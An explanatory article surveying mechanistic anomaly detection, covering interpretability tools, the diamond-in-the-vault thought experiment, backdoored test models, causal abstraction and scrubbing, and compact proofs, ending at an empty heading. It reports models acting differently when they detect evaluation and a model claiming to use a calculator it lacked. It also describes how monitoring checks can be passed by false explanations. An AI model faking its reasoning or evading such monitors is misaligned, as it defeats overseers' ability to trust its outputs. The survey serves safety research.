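# Characterising a trained model's normal internal mechanisms and detecting departures from them in deployment

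## How the same answer can come from different internal processes

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of noticing when a trained neural network reaches an output through an unusual mechanism, even if the output looks fine. "Mechanism" here means the internal computation that produces a given behaviour. The task grew out of AI safety research, and most of its tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that networks learn. Developers mostly check a network's answers on a set of test cases, but two mechanisms can agree on every test case and still differ on one that nobody tried.

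### What is inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed once the model is in use. Its activations are the intermediate results, which it computes afresh for every input. The steps are organised in layers, and each layer works on activations from earlier layers. Most language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that one kind of transformer layer processes the information at each token position, using collections of simple units called neurons, while attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer contains several attention heads running in parallel, each of which copies information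 from tokens, giving some more weight than others. A circuit is a subset of such components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

Working out a mechanism from a model's internal numbers is hard. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tools.

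A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as whether the sentence in the prompt is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers test for use with ablation. They disable a component, often by replacing its activations with their average value, and see whether the output changes. Activation patching instead replaces them with activations from a run on a different input, which lets researchers see which components carry the difference between the two inputs.

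Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that address the problem of neurons with many roles. They rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features match something a person can name. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the network contributed to a particular output. Attribution patching does this with little compute by using gradients (how fast the output changes as each activation changes) to approximate many patching experiments at once. An attribution graph shows features as points and their estimated effects on one another as arrows.

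### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Researchers can use these tools to show that models which behave the same way may compute their answers differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track whether a string of bits so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then let each network read one string, overwrote some of its internal units with the values those units took on a second string, and checked whether the output followed the second string. They looked for the smallest set of units that made this happen more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

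A single model can also switch between mechanisms from one prompt to the next. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, handled several calculations. Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did compute a square root. Asked for the cosine of 23423, which it could not compute, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the attribution graph showed no real calculation. When the prompt included an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand, the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate figure that would lead to it. Someone reading the model's written working would have trouble distinguishing the three processes. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and a computation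 can be present without appearing in the graph.

The number of mechanisms one finds depends partly on how closely one looks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks of similar structure can learn two different algorithms, called Clock and Pizza, for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network implement the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The two networks therefore have different mechanisms at one level of description and the same mechanism at another, so comparing them requires choosing a level first. Even a very simple function can be computed in many ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counts 56 distinct algorithms, at one fixed depth of logical formula, for XOR, the function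 that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

A worry in safety testing is that the test itself may affect the mechanism that produces the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that each one's activations distinguish evaluation from ordinary deployment, at least at some layers. This does not prove that the distinction influences behaviour, but if it does, a model may behave well in tests for a reason that is absent in deployment. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often wrote that it suspected a test.

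### The diamond in the vault

The idea of watching for unusual mechanisms came from a thought experiment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show if the machinery carries out a given plan, and the system picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond in place, but under others somebody swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video looks just as good. More cameras would help for a while, but a sophisticated enough plan could get around those too. Christiano and colleagues see some hope because a predictor that correctly forecasts the picture from a tampered camera must represent the tampering somewhere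 in its computation.

Paul Christiano turned this into a detection problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge. The first step is to collect cases where the diamond appears safe and really is safe. The predictions in these cases follow a very specific pattern, in which views from different angles agree and the stone looks the same from one moment to the next. Something in the weights must account for that pattern. Perhaps the model represents light bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that does not move. Christiano calls this explanation the normal reason. When the model predicts on a new input that the diamond will appear safe, the task is to determine whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction.

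Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a replica between two frames of video. The pixels stay the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation about undisturbed atoms no longer holds. The detector can raise an alarm even if nobody has described any heist in advance. It might also raise an alarm at an honest but novel way of protecting the diamond. Christiano hoped the same approach would catch a model that behaves well in training only to serve some other goal and then behaves differently once deployed.

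### Unusual inputs, outputs and mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection relies on things one can measure. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu gave the example of a factory that measures every widget and rejects those more than a few standard deviations from the average. For an AI system, there may be no measurement that reveals the problem, since successful tampering leaves every sensor reading normal. The Alignment Research Center post therefore proposes looking for inputs that the model processes unusually, even if the inputs themselves are ordinary. The measurements, the input and the model's processing can each be unusual when the other two are normal.

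A model can process an unusual input with its normal mechanism. In Xu's example, a model has learned to add and then receives two numbers larger than any it saw in training. If it adds them with the same algorithm, a detector of mechanistic anomalies should not flag them. The sum would also be unusually large, but if the task is only to say whether the sum is odd or even, the output is ordinary too.

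A routine prompt and a routine computation can still produce a strange output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. On rare occasions, it draws a very unlikely token. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) describes the same difficulty in finding the causes of strange records in data. An extreme value sometimes comes from the normal process, and even the best possible classifier may mistake it for a sign that the process has changed.

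As an example where only the mechanism changes, Christiano suggests a story character who gets a factual question wrong. Suppose this usually happens because the model hasn't learned the fact. In a new story, the model has learned the relevant fact but writes the character as someone who doesn't know it. The new story and its wrong answer look like the earlier ones.

### Why detection needs a trusted set

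Detecting that a mechanism has changed should be easier than explaining it. Suppose a researcher has found a subset of a network's components that fully accounts for its outputs on a collection of well-understood cases, but doesn't know what any of those components represents. If the rest of the network has a large effect on the output for some new input, the researcher has reason to investigate that input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) argues for the approach on these grounds. Because researchers can't yet completely reverse-engineer a large model, the paper proposes first detecting that an unusual mechanism is active and then passing the case to interpretability researchers.

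A detector needs a standard of comparison. Researchers start with a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which they believe the model behaves well for the intended reasons. From it they fit a baseline, a description of normal processing against which they compare new runs. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Erik Jenner and his collaborators describe the task as starting with a model, trusted inputs, and untrusted inputs that may be normal or anomalous. The untrusted inputs are unlabelled; with labels, this would be an ordinary classification problem. They also acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and suspect that finding one is the biggest part of the problem.

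Using a trusted set requires a strong assumption that the model's mechanisms are sound in those cases. If a bad mechanism is already at work in them, the baseline will include it as normal. People can also vouch most easily for simple cases, while the cases they worry about tend to be hard, so a detector must not mistake a change in difficulty for a change in mechanism.

### Test cases and scores

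To test a detector, researchers need models in which they know when the mechanism changes. They can use backdoors, which are behaviours that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In an example from Keenan and colleagues, an image classifier can answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an aeroplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that acts as the trigger. The experimenter knows which pictures contain the pattern and can check the detector's output against that. Christiano also judges that detecting a trigger while the model is running is far easier than inspecting the model at rest to decide whether it has a backdoor. However, backdoors are artificial because someone trains in the second behaviour, whereas the failures that worry safety researchers might first appear in deployment without such training.

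Other test beds resemble the vault more closely. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the vault problem into datasets in which a language model predicts several measurements. The measurements match the facts in the trusted portion of the data but may not in the untrusted portion. The research group EleutherAI introduced "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a flawed rule of thumb when the name is Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer too, so the same correct answer can come from either process. The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and must then separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. In the original version, the detector could succeed just by recognising the name, so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose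 (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names of each type and kept the names in the trusted set out of the test.

Johnston and colleagues distinguish online from offline detection. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and judges each new case as it arrives, which a high-stakes system needs if a single failure could be catastrophic. An offline detector looks at a whole batch of unlabelled cases together. EleutherAI's *mad research update* (2024) explains that this can be easier because, if a model has only a few abnormal ways of working, a batch will contain many examples of each, and they will tend to cluster. This advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a different kind.

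The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. In EleutherAI's experiments, the best online detector averaged 0.87 across the quirky datasets and the best offline detector averaged 0.94. On the questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, the averages were almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.93, so these detectors were detecting more than wrong answers.

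AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but a working alarm also needs a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the alarm flags. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million normal requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. Xu told Filan that the rate could be far lower. If the trusted set holds a million cases and new cases come from exactly the same distribution, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from that set and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases. Conditions are rarely that stable in deployment, because the date changes and users mention news that no training example contained.

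Anyone applying these methods to a real model therefore has to answer three questions. The first is how to describe the model's process precisely enough that it makes sense to ask whether another run used the same one. The second is whether interpretability tools can turn that process into a baseline that holds up on new and harder inputs. The third is what should count as a deviation, since no two inputs produce quite the same activations.

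## Specifying a model's reasoning as a causal model

A network uses an algorithm if the algorithm's intermediate steps take place inside the network and produce its answers. Neither matching outputs nor reading the weights can establish this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since they can list all its numbers and operations, but the list doesn't help them understand it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of those details. It compares the effects of changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and in the network.

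### Swapping one internal value

Researchers first write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For a network that adds three digits, one hypothesis is a causal model with inputs A, B and C, an intermediate variable S = A + B, and an output T = S + C. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of computing it from its rule, and the later rules then run as usual. If C is 2 and someone sets S to 10, T becomes 12, whatever A and B were.

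The network is also a causal model, with one variable for every activation. An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each high-level variable its own separate group of activations and puts the activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm into a leftover group. It also includes a map for each variable from patterns of activation to values. For example, one pattern in the group for S might mean 6 and another 7.

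To test an alignment, researchers use an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a base input and on a source input, copy the activations for one variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. Take 3, 4, 2 as the base, with a sum of 9, and 5, 1, 6 as the source, with a sum of 12. In the algorithm, the source gives S = 6. Putting that value into the base run, where C is still 2, gives 8. If the chosen activations really carry A + B, the network should also answer 8, which is the correct sum for neither input. Activations that carry something else would lead to a different answer:

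| What the copied activations carry | Network's answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| First digit plus second digit | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Second digit plus third digit | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| First digit only | 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 |
| All three digits | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

A single swap can mislead. If the source is 5, 1, 4, the network would answer 8 whether the activations held the sum of the first two digits or the sum of the last two. A complete test of S would cover a million pairs of base and source, because there are 1,000 possible inputs.

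### What counts as passing

For exact causal abstraction, two routes must always lead to the same result. On one route, a researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the resulting activations into high-level values. On the other, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Solve gives the values that all the variables end up with, τ translates activations into high-level values, and ω translates interventions. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the alignment covers, so a single mismatch is enough to fail.

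Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that passes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that four neurons carry each variable. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and the network and the algorithm agreed for all 6,561 choices of a base and one source and all 531,441 choices of a base and two sources.

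Variables seldom have their own neurons in trained networks. In another of the paper's examples, two neurons store two binary inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Each neuron mixes both inputs, but rotating the axes back recovers them exactly. Distributed alignment search learns such rotations. It swaps values in the rotated coordinates, compares the network's outputs with those the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. A person still has to supply the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual causal structure.

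Since learned alignments are rarely perfect, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the two outputs agree without intervention. Geiger and colleagues treat this accuracy as one case of approximate abstraction. The user chooses a measure of similarity, a distribution of interventions to sample from, a statistic to summarise the results and a threshold for success. They suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful account on some kinds of input and a less faithful one on others. An accuracy of 95% could mean a few scattered errors or complete failure on one rare kind of input, and the second would be much worse for a monitor.

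### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposed a related test in *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers make many swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged, rather than making one swap and predicting how the output will change. They begin by redrawing the network as a graph of computations, then draw a second graph for their hypothesis and match each of its steps to a part of the network.

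They then work backwards from the output. Where a part of the network matches a step in the hypothesis, they replace its activations with those from a random input for which that step has the same value. In the three-digit example, they could replace the activations for S on 3, 4, 2 with those from 1, 6, 9, because A + B is 7 in both. Where the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, they can use its activations from any input. They repeat this at every level, so a single run may combine pieces of many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood's tests.

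A hypothesis is scored by how much of its average performance the network keeps after the replacements. On Redwood's scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled at random. One test used a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses balances. The researchers thought that three attention heads did the important computation, with two checking that the sequence started with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and the third checking that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. When they added a detailed account of how the first two heads computed this, the scrubbed network recovered 88% of its performance. A detailed account of the third head gave 84%, and both accounts together gave 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail.

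Redwood also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A simple and widely shared account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. Allowing information to flow along several more routes raised this to 86%.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its score was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for. But he thought the method's main contribution was negative. Explanations scored badly, and the team gave up interpretability work a few months later. He believed nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy size, and he recommended judging methods by practical tasks instead, such as detecting measurement tampering. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had done quite well on the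 test.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing usually relies on an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with small artificial programs whose workings are known. In one case the task is XOR on two bits, but the program always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The hypothesis being tested is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomises the first, and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score because the program is still right half the time.

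In a second case, the program does better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time the total falls by 2 and the error becomes 0, and a quarter of the time the total rises by 2 and the error becomes 4. The average error is still 2, so it doesn't reveal that the hypothesis is false. Checking each case separately would, and interchange intervention accuracy does this by comparing outputs one by one. In the XOR example, the program and the hypothesis disagree on two of the four inputs even before any swap.

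The test worked better in another of the post's experiments, on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. The experimenters scored 24 hypotheses about the order, and the error after scrubbing was larger for hypotheses with more wrong steps. However, causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two procedures that give the same result at every step the hypothesis specifies. For example, if the hypothesis is only that some part of a network sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting method it uses.

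A hypothesis can also pass because it matches the network on the test set, even though the network would do something quite different on other inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious procedure compatible with it. Similarly, Redwood Research acknowledges that if two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one the network detects.

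### Many specifications for one network

Even without averaging, a specification that passes may be one of many that would pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which counted 56 algorithms for XOR, also looked for different explanations that fit a real network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

The researchers first found 85 circuits that computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard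 the same network used both algorithms in many places.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment of the kind the researchers counted, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every explanation of a language model. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

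Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. The paper also considers the pragmatic reply that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control the network, even if others would serve equally well. This reply works for a monitor as long as the competing specifications agree on new inputs. If two specifications fit the trusted set perfectly but disagree on a new input, an alarm from one might mean only that it was the wrong specification.

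Monitoring also requires knowing where in the network each high-level variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show this. An explicit alignment does, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same pair of models can have several valid alignments.

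### Maps that can fit anything

The problem becomes worse if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. They assume that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can;
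- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives correct answers.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the base and source inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

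The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn such maps. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task.

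In this experiment, perfect accuracy was no evidence that the network used the algorithm. But the maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial to testing an alignment. Developers of a monitor could apply this by holding back whole categories of trusted input for testing, instead of a random sample that resembles the rest.

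The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task, while the most complicated maps scored almost perfectly throughout. Linear maps therefore look more informative, but the researchers could not formally justify restricting the analysis to them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task.

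The restriction to linear maps is reasonable only if networks store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger and colleagues prefer a theory that permits any map and treats the choice of map as a hypothesis to test. A monitor restricted to linear maps could miss a mechanism that stores its intermediate values non-linearly.

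Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one internal direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. A linear map can combine the direction and the neuron into a single coordinate, and swapping that coordinate makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

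For example, suppose the idle neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −0.5 for both singular sentences. A positive value on the verb direction would produce a plural verb. The swap copies the sum of the two values from the source and keeps their difference (neuron minus verb direction) from the base. With "man" as the base, the difference is −0.5, and with "woman" as the source, the sum is 0.5. The neuron therefore becomes 0 and the verb direction becomes 0.5, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The swap has let the gender information in the idle neuron, which the model never used, change the verb.

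An ordinary run would show that this hypothesis is false, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". It would not reveal a false hypothesis that also predicted the right outputs on ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using linear maps, found such spurious features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient.

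### Stable and certified circuits

A circuit can also depend too heavily on the examples used to find it. If replacing a few of them with equivalent ones produces a different circuit, the original is a poor basis for a baseline. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against this in *Certified Circuits*. They repeatedly delete examples at random and run an existing circuit-finding method on each reduced dataset. They include a component if it appears in more than a chosen share of the resulting circuits and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise they make no decision and leave the component out of the final circuit.

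They then prove that, with high confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component would be the same for any dataset within a certain number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The number of edits is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where τ is the share of agreement required, p is the probability of deleting each example, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 95% agreement and a deletion probability of 90%, the guarantee covers five edits.

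In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles, the procedure kept neurons that responded to teeth and dropped unstable ones that responded to birds. Across the experiments, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on images unlike those used to find them, and the circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer connections. This suggests that unstable components often reflect accidents of the dataset. The guarantee covers only what the search procedure would find, so a wrong circuit would also be certified if the procedure found it reliably. A trusted set would also differ from a month of real use by far more than five edits.

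*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a circuit may reproduce the network's behaviour on the tested inputs but fail after a tiny change to one of them. The paper uses neural network verification, a set of methods for proving that a property holds over a whole region of inputs, to find circuits with guarantees across continuous ranges. Neither kind of certificate shows that a circuit is the only one that qualifies.

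### Checking a new input against the specification

Once researchers trust a specification, they could use it as a baseline. For each new input, a monitor would calculate the value each high-level variable should have and compare it with the value it reads from the activations. If the three-digit network receives 9, 8, 7, then S should be 17 and the answer should be 24. If the network answers 24 but the monitor reads S as 5, it can flag a possible mechanistic anomaly even though the answer is correct.

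In Geiger and colleagues' construction, the map is defined only for activation patterns that some tested input has produced. This is not a problem with 1,000 inputs, but a large language model will produce a new pattern for almost every prompt, so a monitor that treated each undefined pattern as an anomaly would flag nearly everything. The monitor therefore needs a map that extends to unfamiliar patterns, and some tolerance for imprecise matches. If the map extends badly, as it did for the unfamiliar names, the monitor will raise false alarms even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

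A correct value for S also doesn't prove that the network used it. The network might compute S = 17 but produce its answer without using S. The monitor could test for this with more swaps. It could replace the activations for S with stored ones from 8, 9, 0, where the first two digits also add up to 17, and check that the answer stays at 24. It could then use activations from an input with S = 10 and check that the answer becomes 17. Each test requires running at least part of the network again, which adds computation to every request.

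For many important behaviours, the monitor can't calculate the correct high-level values. In the vault example, one variable might be whether the diamond has moved, and if people could work that out from the input, they wouldn't need the detector. The monitor can still check whether the values it reads are consistent with one another. In the adder, it could check that the values for S and C add up to the value for T without knowing the original digits. This check would miss a case where the network starts from a false value and then follows all the usual rules.

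Most specifications will also cover only part of what a network does. Redwood's best account of induction left 14% of performance unexplained in a very small model. An abnormal mechanism could run entirely through activations the specification doesn't cover, while every specified variable looks normal. The monitor could test for this by replacing those activations with ones from random trusted inputs and checking whether the answer changes more than it usually does on the trusted set. But those activations might also be doing legitimate work.

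Some inputs will fall outside the specification. A causal model of three-digit addition has no variables for a request to translate a letter, so the monitor can't determine whether the network handled that request normally. The operator would have to refuse such requests, let them through unchecked or use another detector. For a general-purpose language model, most requests would fall outside the specification unless researchers could specify a vast range of behaviours. Writing all those specifications by hand is impractical, which is one motive for heuristic explanations, formal accounts that a computer might find and use without anyone having to understand them.

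## Specifying a model's reasoning as a proof or a heuristic explanation

Anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used an account of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A better account should give a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

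### What understanding adds to a proof

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 17 million possible inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

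The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down and copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. Knowing how the network divides into parts let the researchers check far fewer inputs. For the list 17, 50, 8, 23, they checked simpler lists that keep the largest number and the last one and contain at most one other, such as 17, 50, 17, 23 and 8, 50, 8, 23. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The researchers made the proofs even shorter by using the whole account of the mechanism and replacing some exact calculations with worst-case bounds that take less computation.

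| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks only the simpler lists | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Uses the whole account of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Checking the simpler lists took about four million times less computation than checking everything, and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the account more closely.

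Causal scrubbing fills in the unexplained parts of a network at random, but a proof has to assume worst-case values for them. A false explanation therefore can't pass by having errors that happen to cancel, and will usually give only a weak guarantee. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source. The grade has to include the proof's length, because a proof that checks every input gives the best guarantee without explaining anything.

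### Why proof stalls

Assuming the worst case greatly weakens a guarantee when many small errors combine. In these transformers, a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the matrix that determines attention. Its strength is about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next pattern, so dropping all the others causes little error. But the matrix is a product of smaller ones, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation, of the kind a proof could use, for why such errors don't build up.

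The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, concluded that proofs about large networks are not a workable goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that the main difficulty is proving a lack of structure. For example, nobody has a reason to expect the digit 0 to be especially common or rare in π, so a sensible guess is that it makes up a tenth of the digits, but proving this is much harder. Similarly, suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes its result to a later neuron. To prove that the later neuron also detects curves, researchers would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal. In practice, they assume there isn't one until somebody finds it.

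### Estimating instead of proving

ARC wants to make this kind of assumption systematic. It proposes a heuristic estimator, G(quantity | explanation), which estimates a quantity, such as a network's average accuracy, given an explanation. Under the presumption of independence, the estimator treats two things as unrelated unless the explanation includes a connection between them. Unlike a theorem, which stays true, the estimate can change when someone adds to the explanation.

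*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) illustrates this with a small circuit that has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each true half the time. The first layer computes "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃", and the second layer checks whether both results are true. Each result is true a quarter of the time. Mean propagation, which passes only averages from one layer to the next, assumes the two results are independent and so estimates that both are true 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. The correct answer is 1/8, since all three inputs must be true.

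The estimate is too low because both results depend on x₂. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can add the covariance of the two results, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is the average of x₁ times the average of x₃ times the variance of x₂, or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/8.

Covariance propagation applies the same idea to neural networks. It describes each layer's activations by their averages, variances and covariances, and treats them as if they followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose a network's input x is normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1. Two first-layer neurons compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The second layer takes the difference between them and replaces it with 0 if it is negative. Both neurons have an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34, so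 their difference has an average of 0. The estimate of the final output depends on what else the estimator tracks:

| What the estimator tracks | Variance of the difference | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 0 | 0 |
| Averages and variances | 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Averages, variances and covariance | 0.68 + 2 × 0.16 = 1.00 | 0.40 |

The last estimate is exactly right. The two neurons are never active together, so their covariance is negative (−0.16), and ignoring it makes the difference look less variable than it is. In larger networks the method is only approximate, because activations usually don't follow a normal distribution.

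Estimates of this kind could be most useful for events too rare to observe. ARC imagines a program that examines a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds once in a million cases and the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate the three chances separately with about three million. However, the explanation has to account for any hidden cause that always produces all three conditions together, because the true chance would then be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

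An explanation of this kind might be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand. In an early trial, ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for one of the transformers that pick the largest number. The explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees, because it approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

### Counting surprise

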